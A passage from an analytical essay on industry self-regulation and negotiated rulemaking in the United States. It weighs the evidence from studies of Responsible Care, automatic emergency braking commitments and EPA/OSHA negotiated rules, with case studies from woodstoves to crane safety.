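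King and Lenox found no sign that members of Responsible Care improved faster than non-members. Companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to belong, and in the simpler comparisons members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities. But that test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study period, and most members had belonged from the start. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

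A defender of the programme could point out that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the non-members improved faster than before, while the members kept their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways that emissions data do not capture, such as preventing worker accidents.

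For the backstop view, this is better evidence about penalties and outside checks than about the threat of new laws. The companies had reason to fear regulation, but a company that neglected the codes was no more likely than the others to suffer from it. In *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) had already identified such collective-action problems in Responsible Care. King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should administer penalties, and contrasted the programme with the nuclear industry's, which a federal regulator backed.

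The chemical industry later moved partly in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the industry had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

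### Which companies keep their promises

Even without a strong trade association, some companies police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, and the study examined when that commitment led to better compliance.

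Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely when they had poor compliance records. Both findings support the backstop view, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. But they also found that facilities more often kept promises they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions.

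The last finding is hard to reconcile with the bargaining model, in which a bigger threat always extracts more. Perhaps a manager who expects a fine will promise whatever satisfies the inspector, while one who volunteers already intends to improve. The finding fits Ayres and Braithwaite better, because they wanted agencies to start with persuasion and keep severe penalties in the background.

A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. It found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with worse records, so regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny for the right facilities. It is still hard to tell how much the commitments achieved, since well-run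 facilities may be more willing to make them.

These facilities were promising to obey rules that the government had already written, so the studies show more about enforcement than about whether companies would agree to strict rules.

### Automatic emergency braking

Carmakers offer a more direct comparison, because they promised to meet one standard for automatic emergency braking and the government later wrote another. The technology uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit it to nearly all their new cars and light trucks. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

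In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to make the technology compulsory, and NHTSA issued the rule in 2024.

| | 2016 promise | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles covered | At least 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds | All those up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
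| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for all | September 2029 for most manufacturers |

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers have met the final target, and that Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan reached it early. The promise was easy to check, since anyone with a test track can measure whether a car slows by 10 mph.

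It probably sped up adoption too. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of automatic emergency braking. Two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear visibility systems, reached only about 70% while the government encouraged them through its consumer ratings programme. The comparison is rough because the technologies differ and emergency braking was also in the ratings.

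But the promise required little. Its tests went no faster than 25 mph, and the vast majority of the deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. NHTSA estimated that its own rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The agency also observed that buyers may demand pedestrian braking less readily because it protects people outside the car.

Who wrote the text does not explain the whole gap. The technology improved between 2016 and 2024, and a 62 mph requirement might have been impossible at the start. Many cars also perform far better than the promise required, partly because IIHS has made its own published tests harder and added pedestrians. This outside scrutiny works through carmakers' reputations, without any legal penalty. Even so, only about 65% of new vehicles in 2022 met the tests in the government's ratings programme, and NHTSA considered those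 tests too weak to prevent many serious crashes.

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected to the stricter version and asked NHTSA to reconsider it (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The agency left the rule largely unchanged in November 2024, which the association's president called "a disastrous decision". The association sued in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

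On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the extension as done in its headline, but the agency must still take comments and issue a final rule, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. NHTSA explained that in preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

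Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of the technology. But a car can have automatic braking and still fail the new tests, so that figure doesn't refute NHTSA's point. A better objection is that NHTSA itself said in 2024 that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both the car ahead and the pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. Still, the rule requires every new model to do this reliably, and some manufacturers may need longer than others.

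In the bargaining model, *p* stayed below 1 even after Congress ordered a rule and the agency issued it. Carmakers that expect further delays or a weaker text have less reason to spend money on meeting the current one. Until the federal deadline, no federal safety standard stops a company from selling a new car whose brakes meet only the 2016 promise.

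## Studies comparing negotiated rules with ordinary ones

If Harter was right about bargaining, negotiated rules should do measurably better than ordinary ones. Federal agencies have used both procedures since 1983, so researchers have been able to compare how long the rules took, how many ended up in court, and what the people involved thought of them. None of these comparisons measured how strict the rules were, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

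### Speed

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested whether negotiation had brought the faster rules and fewer lawsuits that Congress hoped for. He searched the Federal Register for every negotiation that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996 and found 67. Of these, 35 had led to a final rule, 19 had not yet done so, and agencies had abandoned the other 13. Many of the 35 had little to do with safety, such as those on student loans and on telephones that work with hearing aids.

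He timed each rule from the agency's notice that it intended to negotiate to the publication of the final rule. The average was 835 days. A rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River took only 179 days. An EPA rule to protect farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, nearly seven years, partly because one party left the committee and the agency had to finish without full agreement.

Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules from the late 1980s, nearly all of them ordinary, and found that they took an average of 1,108 days. Four negotiated rules from the same period averaged 778 days. A government review led by Vice President Al Gore relied on that difference to claim that negotiation saves time. When Coglianese later included the EPA's eight other finished negotiated rules, most of the difference disappeared.

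| EPA negotiated rules counted | Average days | Difference from 1,108 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's four | 778 | 330 fewer |
| All 12 finished by the end of 1996 | 1,013 | 95 fewer |
| Those 12 plus three unfinished, as if they had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 | 21 more |
| The 12 without the farmworker rule | 876 | 232 fewer |
| The same 11, stopping the clock early on one delayed rule | 750 | 358 fewer |

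Harter replied in a 2000 article, *Assessing the Assessors*. Freeman and Langbein report that he argued Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. By Harter's count, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%.

Two rules, the farmworker rule and a rule on equipment leaks in chemical plants, are enough to produce a gap of that size. The committee for the leaks rule was finishing its work in mid-1990, when Congress was about to amend the Clean Air Act, and the EPA then included the committee's text in a much larger rule that came out in 1994. If we exclude the farmworker rule and count the time for the leaks rule only up to July 1990, when its committee announced its last open meeting, the average is 750 days, or 32% below the figure for EPA rules in general.

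Both changes have problems. Coglianese pointed out that ordinary rules are also delayed when Congress changes the law, and the 1,108 days include those delays. Leaving out the farmworker rule shows only how long negotiation takes when it works. An agency deciding whether to negotiate can't know in advance that nobody will walk out, so it should count the failures too.

Coglianese's method also made negotiation look faster in one respect. He timed each rule from its public notice, whereas Kerwin and Furlong timed it from its entry into the EPA's internal tracking system. By the time of the notice, officials had often spent months deciding whether to negotiate and with whom. For the four rules that both studies timed, his average is 131 days shorter. If the same difference applied to all 12 rules, their average would be 1,144 days, slightly longer than the EPA's usual time.

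Negotiation therefore probably made little difference to how quickly the EPA made rules, though 12 rules are too few to be sure. In his rejoinder, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese stood by all his findings and accused Harter of disregarding basic standards of empirical research.

### Lawsuits

In the 1980s officials told Congress that about 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former EPA head, and found no analysis behind it. From 1987 to 1991 the EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases in the federal appeals courts, a rate of about 26%. The rate was 35% among the more important rules under two major environmental statutes.

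Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules (50%) in court. The gap between negotiated and ordinary rules narrows when comparing rules of similar importance. Among major rules, mostly those costing the economy at least $100 million a year, opponents challenged 57% overall and three of the four negotiated ones. Among less costly but still significant rules, they challenged 30% of ordinary rules and three of the eight negotiated ones.

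With only 12 negotiated rules, luck could easily explain the difference. If each rule had a 35% chance of a lawsuit, independently of the others, six or more would end up in court about 21% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits, but it is stronger evidence against the Gore review's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. If the true rate were 20%, six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

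A negotiated rule can still be challenged in court. When a committee finished negotiating a rule on cleaner gasoline, a trade publication called it "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute had sued because the EPA planned to publish data about individual refiners' fuel. An association of tank-truck companies, which had no seat on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable for fuel that didn't meet the standard. The EPA settled with all three.

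According to Freeman and Langbein, Harter argued that none of the lawsuits challenged a rule that matched the committee's agreement. If so, the fault lay with the agency's changes or with parts of the rule that the committee had never discussed. That is a fair defence of the negotiators, whose promise not to sue covers only the text they agreed on.

But Coglianese's account of a rule on wood furniture coatings is hard to reconcile with Harter's claim. Environmental groups on that committee worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some chemicals as being of potential concern. Three chemical trade associations that had not taken part then sued over the list. The committee had reached agreement partly by shifting a burden to companies outside the committee. For an agency that wants to avoid litigation, such a lawsuit counts even if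 every committee member kept their word.

The number of lawsuits is not a reliable measure of how strict the rules were, because plaintiffs sued for different reasons. Businesses brought most of the suits, and presumably would not have sued over a rule that cost them nothing, but many of their objections were narrow, such as the oil companies' complaint about confidential data. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, joined a challenge to a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground because it wanted the rule to cover more kinds of seepage.

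### How agencies choose which rules to negotiate

Because agencies choose which rules to negotiate, these comparisons can mislead in either direction. Suppose half of an agency's rules are contentious and, without negotiation, 60% of those end up in court, compared with 20% of the rest, for an average of 40%. Suppose also that negotiation cuts the risk by a quarter for every rule, to 45% and 15%. If the agency negotiates only contentious rules, 45% of those will end up in court, which is above the 40% average, so negotiation will seem to cause lawsuits. If it negotiates only the easy ones, the rate will be 15%, and negotiation will seem to prevent most lawsuits.

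Coglianese thought agencies picked easier rules to negotiate, which would make negotiation look better than it was. The Act's criteria steer agencies towards rules likely to produce agreement, and agencies can abandon a negotiation that is going badly. He found two rules for which the EPA had rejected or given up on negotiation, and opponents later challenged both in court. He also found that the EPA had not negotiated an unusual proportion of major rules. Of its negotiated rules, 33% were major, compared with 29% of the important rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study.

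Freeman and Langbein raised the opposite possibility, that agencies negotiate the rules they expect to be most contentious or least understand. They had some evidence for this, because participants in negotiations described more issues, and more sides to each issue, than participants in ordinary rulemaking did. (People who have spent months in a negotiation may also be better at noticing such things.)

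A study can match negotiated rules with ordinary ones by cost or subject, but not by everything officials knew when choosing which rules to negotiate. The best remedy would be to have officials nominate suitable rules and then choose at random which ones to negotiate. Freeman and Langbein proposed an experiment with random assignment, but no agency had tried one.

### What participants thought

Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, then asked 51 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings the same questions. They chose the ordinary rules to resemble the negotiated ones in date, statute, subject, complexity and likely impact. Participants rated each rule and the way it was made on a scale from −5 to +5. Langbein and Kerwin published the comparison in 2000, and Freeman and Langbein reproduce the results.

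| Average rating | Ordinary | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| The process overall | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefits to the participant's organisation | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| The participant's own ability to comply | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| The EPA's ability to implement the rule | 0.9 | 1.6 |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant. When the researchers controlled for each person's type of organisation, the complexity of the rule and several other factors, people still rated the negotiated process about 2.5 points higher.

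The interviews also support Harter's claim that negotiation spreads information. When interviewers asked participants what they had learned, 19% of the answers from ordinary rulemakings were "nothing", compared with none of the answers from negotiations. People in negotiations learned mainly from each other, while those in ordinary rulemakings learned mainly from the EPA.

Negotiation did not clearly give participants more influence overall. They had more effect on the proposed rule, while people in ordinary rulemakings had more effect on changes between the proposal and the final rule. Similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 44%, thought somebody had disproportionate influence. Within the negotiations, 41% of environmental representatives said they had little or no effect on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business representatives. Freeman and Langbein report a similar disparity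 in ordinary rulemaking.

Negotiation took 26% of participants' available resources, compared with 14% for ordinary rulemaking. Participants in negotiations also reported more staff time, 2,224 hours compared with 378, but most of that difference came from EPA officials, who were only in the negotiated sample. Most people in both groups thought that taking part was worth the resources it took.

The sample probably overrepresented successful negotiations. Seven of the eight ended in agreement, and only six of the 101 interviewees came from the one that failed. Kerwin and Langbein dropped the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding its participants. Including EPA officials, who were among the most enthusiastic participants, may also have raised the simple averages for negotiated rules, although the 2.5-point estimate allows for this.

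Coglianese suggested another explanation for the high ratings, that people who have put so much work into a rule want to believe it was worth it. Freeman and Langbein replied that 95% of participants in negotiations named something they disliked. They also argued that if people accept a rule as legitimate, it doesn't much matter why. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is acceptance, but it gives no reason to trust the participants' view that the rule itself was better.

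### Why satisfaction is a poor guide to safety

A manufacturer would rate its ability to comply highly if a rule required only what its factory already did. Participants also rated the process more highly when the rule brought their organisation larger net benefits, which for a company could include avoiding the cost of safer equipment.

Environmental groups would be more likely to object to a weak rule, and of all the groups in the negotiations, they rated the process lowest. The gap between their ratings and the EPA's was no longer statistically significant once Kerwin and Langbein controlled for other factors, but one of those factors was how much the rule benefited the participant's organisation. An environmental group that thought the rule too weak might well have given a low score for benefits, in which case the control would have removed the effect of that objection on its rating of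 the process.

People outside the committee may have yet another view. The interviews covered the negotiation over cleaner gasoline. Coglianese recounts that after the new fuel went on sale, drivers reported headaches and dizziness from an additive called MTBE, which also contaminated groundwater. The committee was not solely to blame, because the Clean Air Act had required oxygenated fuel. Still, interviews with the negotiators could not show how the rule affected people who breathed the fumes or drank the water.

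The negotiations were also less often about stringency. When participants listed the issues they had to decide, 52% of answers from ordinary rulemakings concerned the standard itself, including its level and timing, compared with 31% from negotiations. Compliance and implementation accounted for 39% of answers from ordinary rulemakings and 58% from negotiations. If the EPA tended to settle the limit first and negotiate the details afterwards, good results from its committees would not show that industry can be trusted to help set the limit.

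This makes the lack of evidence on enforcement more frustrating, because enforcement is where these committees might have helped most. The closest measure in the interviews is the EPA's ability to implement the rule, and the difference on that measure could easily be due to chance. Freeman and Langbein knew of no study that compared compliance with negotiated and ordinary rules. They suggested counting violation notices and penalties for both kinds of rule, which would at least show how inspectors enforced them.

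### The rise and decline of the procedure

ACUS first recommended negotiated rulemaking in 1982, as an experiment. Agencies issued 11 negotiated rules by the end of 1990 and another 24 in the next six years. Politicians caused some of that growth. In 1993 President Clinton told 18 departments and agencies to find at least one rule to negotiate, or explain why they couldn't, and by 1997 Congress had passed at least a dozen laws that required negotiation on particular subjects. Even so, negotiated rules made up less than 0.1% of all final rules between 1983 and 1996.

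Agencies had practical reasons to avoid negotiated rulemaking. An early EPA report found that the agency's managers spent far more time on a negotiation than they usually would on a single rule. Setting up an official committee also took extra paperwork. The Food and Drug Administration ruled out negotiation for its food-labelling rules because Congress had set a tight deadline. The procedure also lost its main sponsor, ACUS, which had closed by 1997 and did not reopen until 2010.

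The EPA, which had used negotiation more than any other agency, lost interest early. Freeman and Langbein wrote that it started no negotiations under Clinton, though Coglianese lists one from 1993, on small engines. By 2014 Schuck and Kochevar were describing the procedure's "rise and fall". They still thought it valuable where the parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions, and where the ordinary procedure has become too slow.

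In 2017 ACUS again considered negotiation, presenting it as one of several ways for agencies to consult the public. By 2025 and 2026 agencies were using it mainly where Congress required it. The Education Department is the clearest example, because a 1992 law requires it to negotiate student-aid rules before proposing them. In 2025 it convened committees on loan forgiveness for public servants and on new limits for student borrowing. The legal requirement gives the department less freedom to choose only easy subjects, which removes part of the selection problem. But these committees deal with who can borrow and on what terms rather than with safety, so most evidence on negotiated safety rules still comes from the 1980s and 1990s.

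## What negotiated safety committees agreed, case by case

To judge how strict a negotiated rule was, we need to compare it with what companies were already doing and with what the government would probably have required without an agreement.

In *Negotiation as a Means of Developing and Implementing Environmental and Occupational Health*, Caldart and Ashford (1999) made that comparison for three EPA rules on air pollution and four OSHA limits on workplace chemicals. They counted a negotiated rule as better if it protected people more than they would have expected from the ordinary procedure. They also asked whether it spread cleaner technology through an industry or led companies to invent some. Their test depends on guessing what the ordinary procedure would have produced, and they applied it to only seven cases. They also left out EPA negotiations in which a party walked out or the agency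 changed the text. But unlike the larger studies, theirs checked the limits against what factories could achieve.

### Woodstoves

In the mid-1980s Americans were installing between two-thirds of a million and a million new woodstoves a year, and in some places stoves had become the main source of air pollution. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the State of New York had sued the EPA over a group of chemicals in the smoke, some of which probably cause cancer. The settlement set a deadline for a stove rule, negotiated or not.

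The manufacturers also wanted a federal rule. Oregon and Colorado had set inconsistent limits, and more states were threatening to follow. A small company might have had to test the same stove separately in each state. David Doniger, who negotiated for the NRDC, explained in *Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA* (1987) that the states kept up the pressure during the talks. They would join in a good federal standard, but would go their own way if the committee produced a bad one or none.

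The committee brought together stove makers, environmental groups, states, a consumer group and the EPA, and met six times between March and August 1986. Its main problem was how to regulate two kinds of stove. Those with a catalyst, which burns off some of the smoke, could meet a lower limit when new but needed more maintenance. The committee set separate limits, so from 1990 new catalytic stoves could emit up to 4.1 grams of particles an hour and other new stoves up to 7.5 grams.

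For stoves without a catalyst, the industry had first proposed a limit of 12.7 grams an hour, while the environmental groups, states and consumer group had asked for 5 grams by 1990. The two sides weighted the test results differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the industry clearly made a large concession. Caldart and Ashford cite a trade publication that reported the agreement would cut particle emissions by 70%.

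Caldart and Ashford still thought the committee had missed an opportunity. By accepting the industry's case for two limits, it let manufacturers keep selling the design that was dirtier when new, and gave them little reason to invent a better one. This criticism is weaker because the EPA's calculations for the committee suggested that the best stoves of each kind would emit similar amounts over their lifetimes. Many catalysts did later deteriorate within three to five years, so a single limit of 4.1 grams might have favoured stoves that were clean mainly in the laboratory.

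The 1988 rule for residential wood heaters was easy to check in a shop. According to EPA's *Compliance Requirements for 1988 NSPS for Residential Wood Heaters*, a manufacturer could not sell a model until it had passed tests at an accredited laboratory. Certification later had serious failures, however.

The rule was much worse at keeping up with technology. The law requires the EPA to review such limits every eight years, but the agency did not begin a review until about 2001, according to Alliance for Green Heat's *The EPA's role regulating wood stove emissions* (2022). Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations* dates the revised limits to 2015, 27 years after the original rule. At the fourth negotiating meeting, an official from the White House budget office had proposed, without warning, tightening the limits automatically every four years based on the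 average emissions of the stoves people bought. The committee did not take up the idea.

Doniger had also taken part in an earlier negotiation over truck engines, which produced the kind of trade Harter hoped for. Congress wanted the EPA to base its emission standards on the best engines on the market, but the agency had held back because a company could not sell an engine that failed to meet the standard. The committee agreed on a formula for a fine that would let a company keep selling such an engine while it caught up. Truck makers got protection against a last-minute failure, and the NRDC removed an excuse for weak standards. But Doniger thought few rules offered such an opportunity, and he found it hard to imagine what would persuade an industry to negotiate without the special circumstances of these two cases.

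### Coke ovens and wood furniture

Coke ovens bake coal into coke for making steel, and toxic gases leak around their doors and lids. In 1992 the EPA estimated the cancer risk to exposed people at one in 100. Congress had already required the agency to issue a rule by the end of that year and had written much of it. For the limits due in 1998, Congress set both the weakest standard the EPA could choose and a stricter one that would apply automatically if the agency missed its deadline. The automatic standard allowed no more than 3% of the doors on most ovens to leak, while the weakest permitted standard amounted to a limit of about 5%.

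The steel industry therefore had strong reasons to reach an agreement, and it did so in October 1992 with unions, environmental groups, states and the EPA. But the committee chose the equivalent of the weakest standard Congress allowed. It also converted the limits into 30-day averages, such as 3.8% for most doors. A plant can exceed an average on bad days if it makes up for them on good ones, so an average of 3.8% is not necessarily stricter than a maximum of 5%.

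The law called for the lowest emission rate that any plant of the same kind achieved in practice, whatever the cost. One plant in Virginia used a different type of oven with no leaking doors. The committee considered only conventional ovens, which the EPA arguably had the legal discretion to do, and it underestimated how well even those could perform. Six months after the final rule came out in 1993, an EPA survey found that most plants could already meet the 1998 limits easily, and that some averaged only 1–2% leaking doors.

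The rule probably still made a difference. Performance slipped after that first survey and improved again as 1998 approached, which suggests that plants had been testing whether they could comply and would not have kept up the effort without the rule. But the limits could have been much tighter. An EPA official said at the time that companies on the main compliance schedule would not have to make further improvements for almost thirty years.

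A strong default rule gives an industry a reason to agree, but it doesn't stop the other parties from settling for less. The other committee members made concessions partly because they believed the steel companies, which insisted that the limits Congress had written would close most of the country's coke ovens. The unions, which wanted cleaner air at work but also wanted to keep the jobs, helped to persuade the environmental groups. Most of the data on costs and performance came from the companies and the union. Caldart and Ashford argue that the EPA should have spent its money on finding out what the ovens could do instead of on making the negotiation succeed.

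The committee did better on enforcement. The rule requires certified observers, independent of the company but paid for by the industry, to check for leaks every day. An EPA engineer recalled that the industry offered this at one of the meetings, though neither his agency nor the environmental groups had asked for it. In some places the observer had an office at the plant and was in effect an employee. Even so, the people Caldart and Ashford interviewed agreed that the negotiation had made monitoring more frequent and more accurate.

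Caldart and Ashford thought the wood furniture rule did the most of the three air rules to encourage new technology. It limited the toxic chemicals in a coating relative to its solid content, so a company could comply by buying a cleaner varnish instead of installing equipment to clean its exhaust. Manufacturers knew which substitutes might work, and the industry agreed to report regularly on new ones. But the committee applied one limit to the whole industry, although some branches could have met a stricter one. It also drew up a list of banned cleaning solvents that EPA specialists considered too short, and the agency proposed it unchanged. This supports Funk's complaint that an agency in a negotiation may stop using its own judgement.

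### Gasoline

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required cleaner gasoline in the nine smoggiest American cities from January 1995. Congress set the main requirements itself, including a benzene limit of 1%, compared with an average of about 1.5% in summer gasoline at the time. A committee of oil refiners, car makers, producers of ethanol and other additives, states and environmental groups negotiated the rest of the rule and reached agreement in August 1991. If the talks had failed, the EPA would have had to write that part alone.

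Much of the gasoline committee's work concerned how to measure compliance. A refiner could keep every batch within 1% benzene, or it could average 0.95% with no batch above 1.3%. Unlike the coke-oven committee's averages, the averaging option required slightly cleaner fuel in return for flexibility. Refiners that chose it also had to pay for independent surveys of the gasoline on sale in the cities.

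Corn growers and ethanol producers then objected to the agreement because it made no special allowance for ethanol, which makes gasoline evaporate more easily and so worsens smog. In October 1992, a month before the presidential election, President George H. W. Bush promised them an allowance. The Clinton administration dropped his plan and instead tried to help ethanol by requiring 30% of the oxygen in the new fuel to come from renewable sources. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 1995 because the law gave the EPA no power to impose it.

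Caldart and Ashford left the gasoline case out of their comparison because the EPA's final rule differed from the committee's text. But the case shows that an agreement may be worth little to the members who keep to it. Refiners had to plan investments while two presidents reopened a question the refiners thought the committee had settled.

### Chemicals in the workplace

OSHA's talks on benzene, which causes leukaemia, failed. In 1978 the agency cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1, but the Supreme Court overturned the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not shown that the old one left a significant risk. In 1983 the agency asked unions and companies to negotiate and paid part of the cost, but didn't attend the meetings.

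The unions wanted a limit of 1 ppm, but the companies disagreed among themselves. Rubber manufacturers had been meeting 1 ppm since the late 1970s, oil and chemical companies wanted 2 ppm, and steelmakers had trouble meeting even 10 ppm. Oil companies also feared that an official finding of significant risk would help people who sued them over gasoline fumes.

According to Michael Wright, who negotiated for the United Steelworkers, the talks were going well until C. Boyden Gray contacted both sides on behalf of Vice President George Bush. Gray assured them that the administration would not approve any benzene rule they disliked. Companies reportedly took this to mean that there didn't have to be a rule at all, and they lost interest. In the bargaining model, Gray's assurance lowered *p*, the chance that the agency would act alone.

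The Steelworkers and others then went to court to force OSHA to act. In 1987, after an ordinary rulemaking, OSHA lowered the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, as the unions had wanted. It estimated that the change would prevent 43 to 136 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers exposed throughout their working lives. The agency had better scientific evidence than in 1978 and explained it more carefully.

OSHA's absence was probably not the main cause of the failure, because unions and companies also negotiated limits for formaldehyde and butadiene without the agency, and they reached agreement both times.

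OSHA set a formaldehyde limit of 1 ppm in 1987, and the unions sued for 0.5 ppm or less. In 1989 an appeals court told the agency to tighten the limit or justify it better. The companies now had good reason to expect a limit of 0.5 ppm, and they accepted 0.75 ppm. Fear of a 0.5 ppm limit had already led suppliers to develop resins with little or no formaldehyde, which helped bring the cost of reducing exposure below half of earlier estimates.

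For butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, OSHA proposed a limit of 2 ppm in 1990 and the industry wanted 4. In 1995 a study funded by rubber producers confirmed that the chemical was causing cancer in workers. The two sides agreed on 1 ppm, half of what OSHA had proposed. In return, the companies could rely on respirators during irregular peaks in exposure. OSHA would normally have required them to control the chemical at its source unless they could show that this was impossible. The industry had told OSHA that those peaks were the main obstacle to meeting even 2 ppm. Caldart and Ashford concluded that equipment good enough for 2 ppm in routine operation could probably reach 1 ppm, so the companies had conceded less than it appeared.

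OSHA did take part in the talks on MDA, an ingredient of paints and coatings that probably causes cancer. The committee recommended a limit of 10 parts per billion in 1987, when average exposure was about 250. OSHA estimated that only 400 workers were exposed and that compliance would be cheap, at $5,450 a year for each employer. The companies also knew that the EPA would regulate MDA if OSHA did not. The agency still took five years to turn the recommendation into a final rule, and its explanation of the rule gave no reason for the delay.

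### Steel frames and cranes

OSHA also formed a committee in 1994 to revise its rule for putting up steel frames, bringing together the ironworkers' union, steel erectors, other builders and manufacturers. The old rule generally required protection from falls only above 25 or 30 feet, and it would have stayed in force if the talks had failed.

The new rule, issued in January 2001, lowered the height at which most of these workers needed fall protection to 15 feet. But it let connectors, who guide beams into place and bolt them, work untied at heights up to 30 feet, partly because a tied worker can't easily dodge a swinging beam. Workers laying the edge of a metal deck got a similar exception. The committee's rule was therefore stricter than the old steel rule but much less strict than the usual rule elsewhere in construction, which set the height at 6 feet. OSHA expected the whole rule to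 prevent 30 deaths a year.

Some of the requirements were easy to enforce. For example, every column needs at least four anchor bolts to stop it from toppling, and an inspector can count them. Another requirement, meant to push technology forward, was that painted beams pass a test for slipperiness from July 2006. OSHA withdrew it six months before that date because suitable coatings and test methods were not ready.

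The committee on cranes agreed faster than OSHA could act. Its 23 members, who included crane makers, construction companies, unions, insurers and electric utilities, finished a draft in July 2004 after a year of meetings. The existing rule dated from 1971 and relied on private standards from the 1960s. The draft required builders to check the ground under a crane, keep the crane away from live power lines, and use operators who had passed an independent test.

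OSHA did not propose the rule until October 2008, after two crane collapses in New York City that year had killed nine people, and issued it in August 2010. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 22 deaths a year. If it had finished within two years of the agreement, the rule would have applied four years earlier and prevented about 88 more deaths by that estimate.

Operator certification took even longer. The committee was full of people who knew cranes, but OSHA read its wording as requiring certificates to cover both the type of crane and its lifting capacity, and many operators held certificates that covered only the type. The agency postponed the requirement from 2014 to 2017 and then to 2018, when it dropped the capacity requirement.

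### Track workers and truck drivers

Before 1997 no general federal rule protected railway track workers from passing trains. Each railroad had its own safety rules, which would have remained the main protection without an agreement on something better. In 1994 the Federal Railroad Administration formed a committee of railroads, unions and its own officials. The committee agreed on a text the following year, and the agency kept most of it in the final rule, issued in December 1996.

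Under the rule, someone must arrange protection from trains and explain it to the crew before work begins. A lookout must warn the crew early enough for everyone to be clear of the track at least 15 seconds before the train arrives. A worker who believes in good faith that the protection is inadequate can refuse to go onto the track. Many railroads probably did some of this already, but the rule turned company practice into duties that federal inspectors could enforce.

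Clear duties don't guarantee compliance. In April 2016 an Amtrak train killed two track workers at Chester, Pennsylvania, after a shift change left their track unprotected. The accident happened because people did not follow the procedure, rather than because the procedure had a gap, though a single accident is little evidence of the rule's overall effect.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed the most easily checked part of a committee's agreement on training new truck drivers. The federal training rule, in place since 2004, covered four subjects, including working hours and health, but not how to drive. An appeals court found it inadequate in 2005, and in 2012 Congress ordered a new rule that included practice behind the wheel. Safety groups and the Teamsters union later sued over the delay. The agency then convened a committee of trucking and bus companies, driving schools,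 unions, state officials and safety groups, which reached agreement in May 2015.

The committee's text required at least 30 hours behind the wheel for anyone learning to drive a tractor-trailer. The agency proposed this minimum in March 2016 but dropped it from the final rule in December because it had no good evidence linking a minimum number of hours to fewer crashes. Instead, trainees must practise every required skill until the instructor judges them proficient.

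The agency had a point, since 30 hours of bad teaching may be less useful than 15 hours of good teaching. But an inspector can check a logbook against a minimum number of hours, while it is hard to prove that an instructor's judgement was wrong. A school that charges for training also has a reason to pass its students, though they must still pass a state driving test. Even without the minimum, the rule was stricter than the old one, but new drivers did not have to comply until February 2022.

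### When agreement moved an industry

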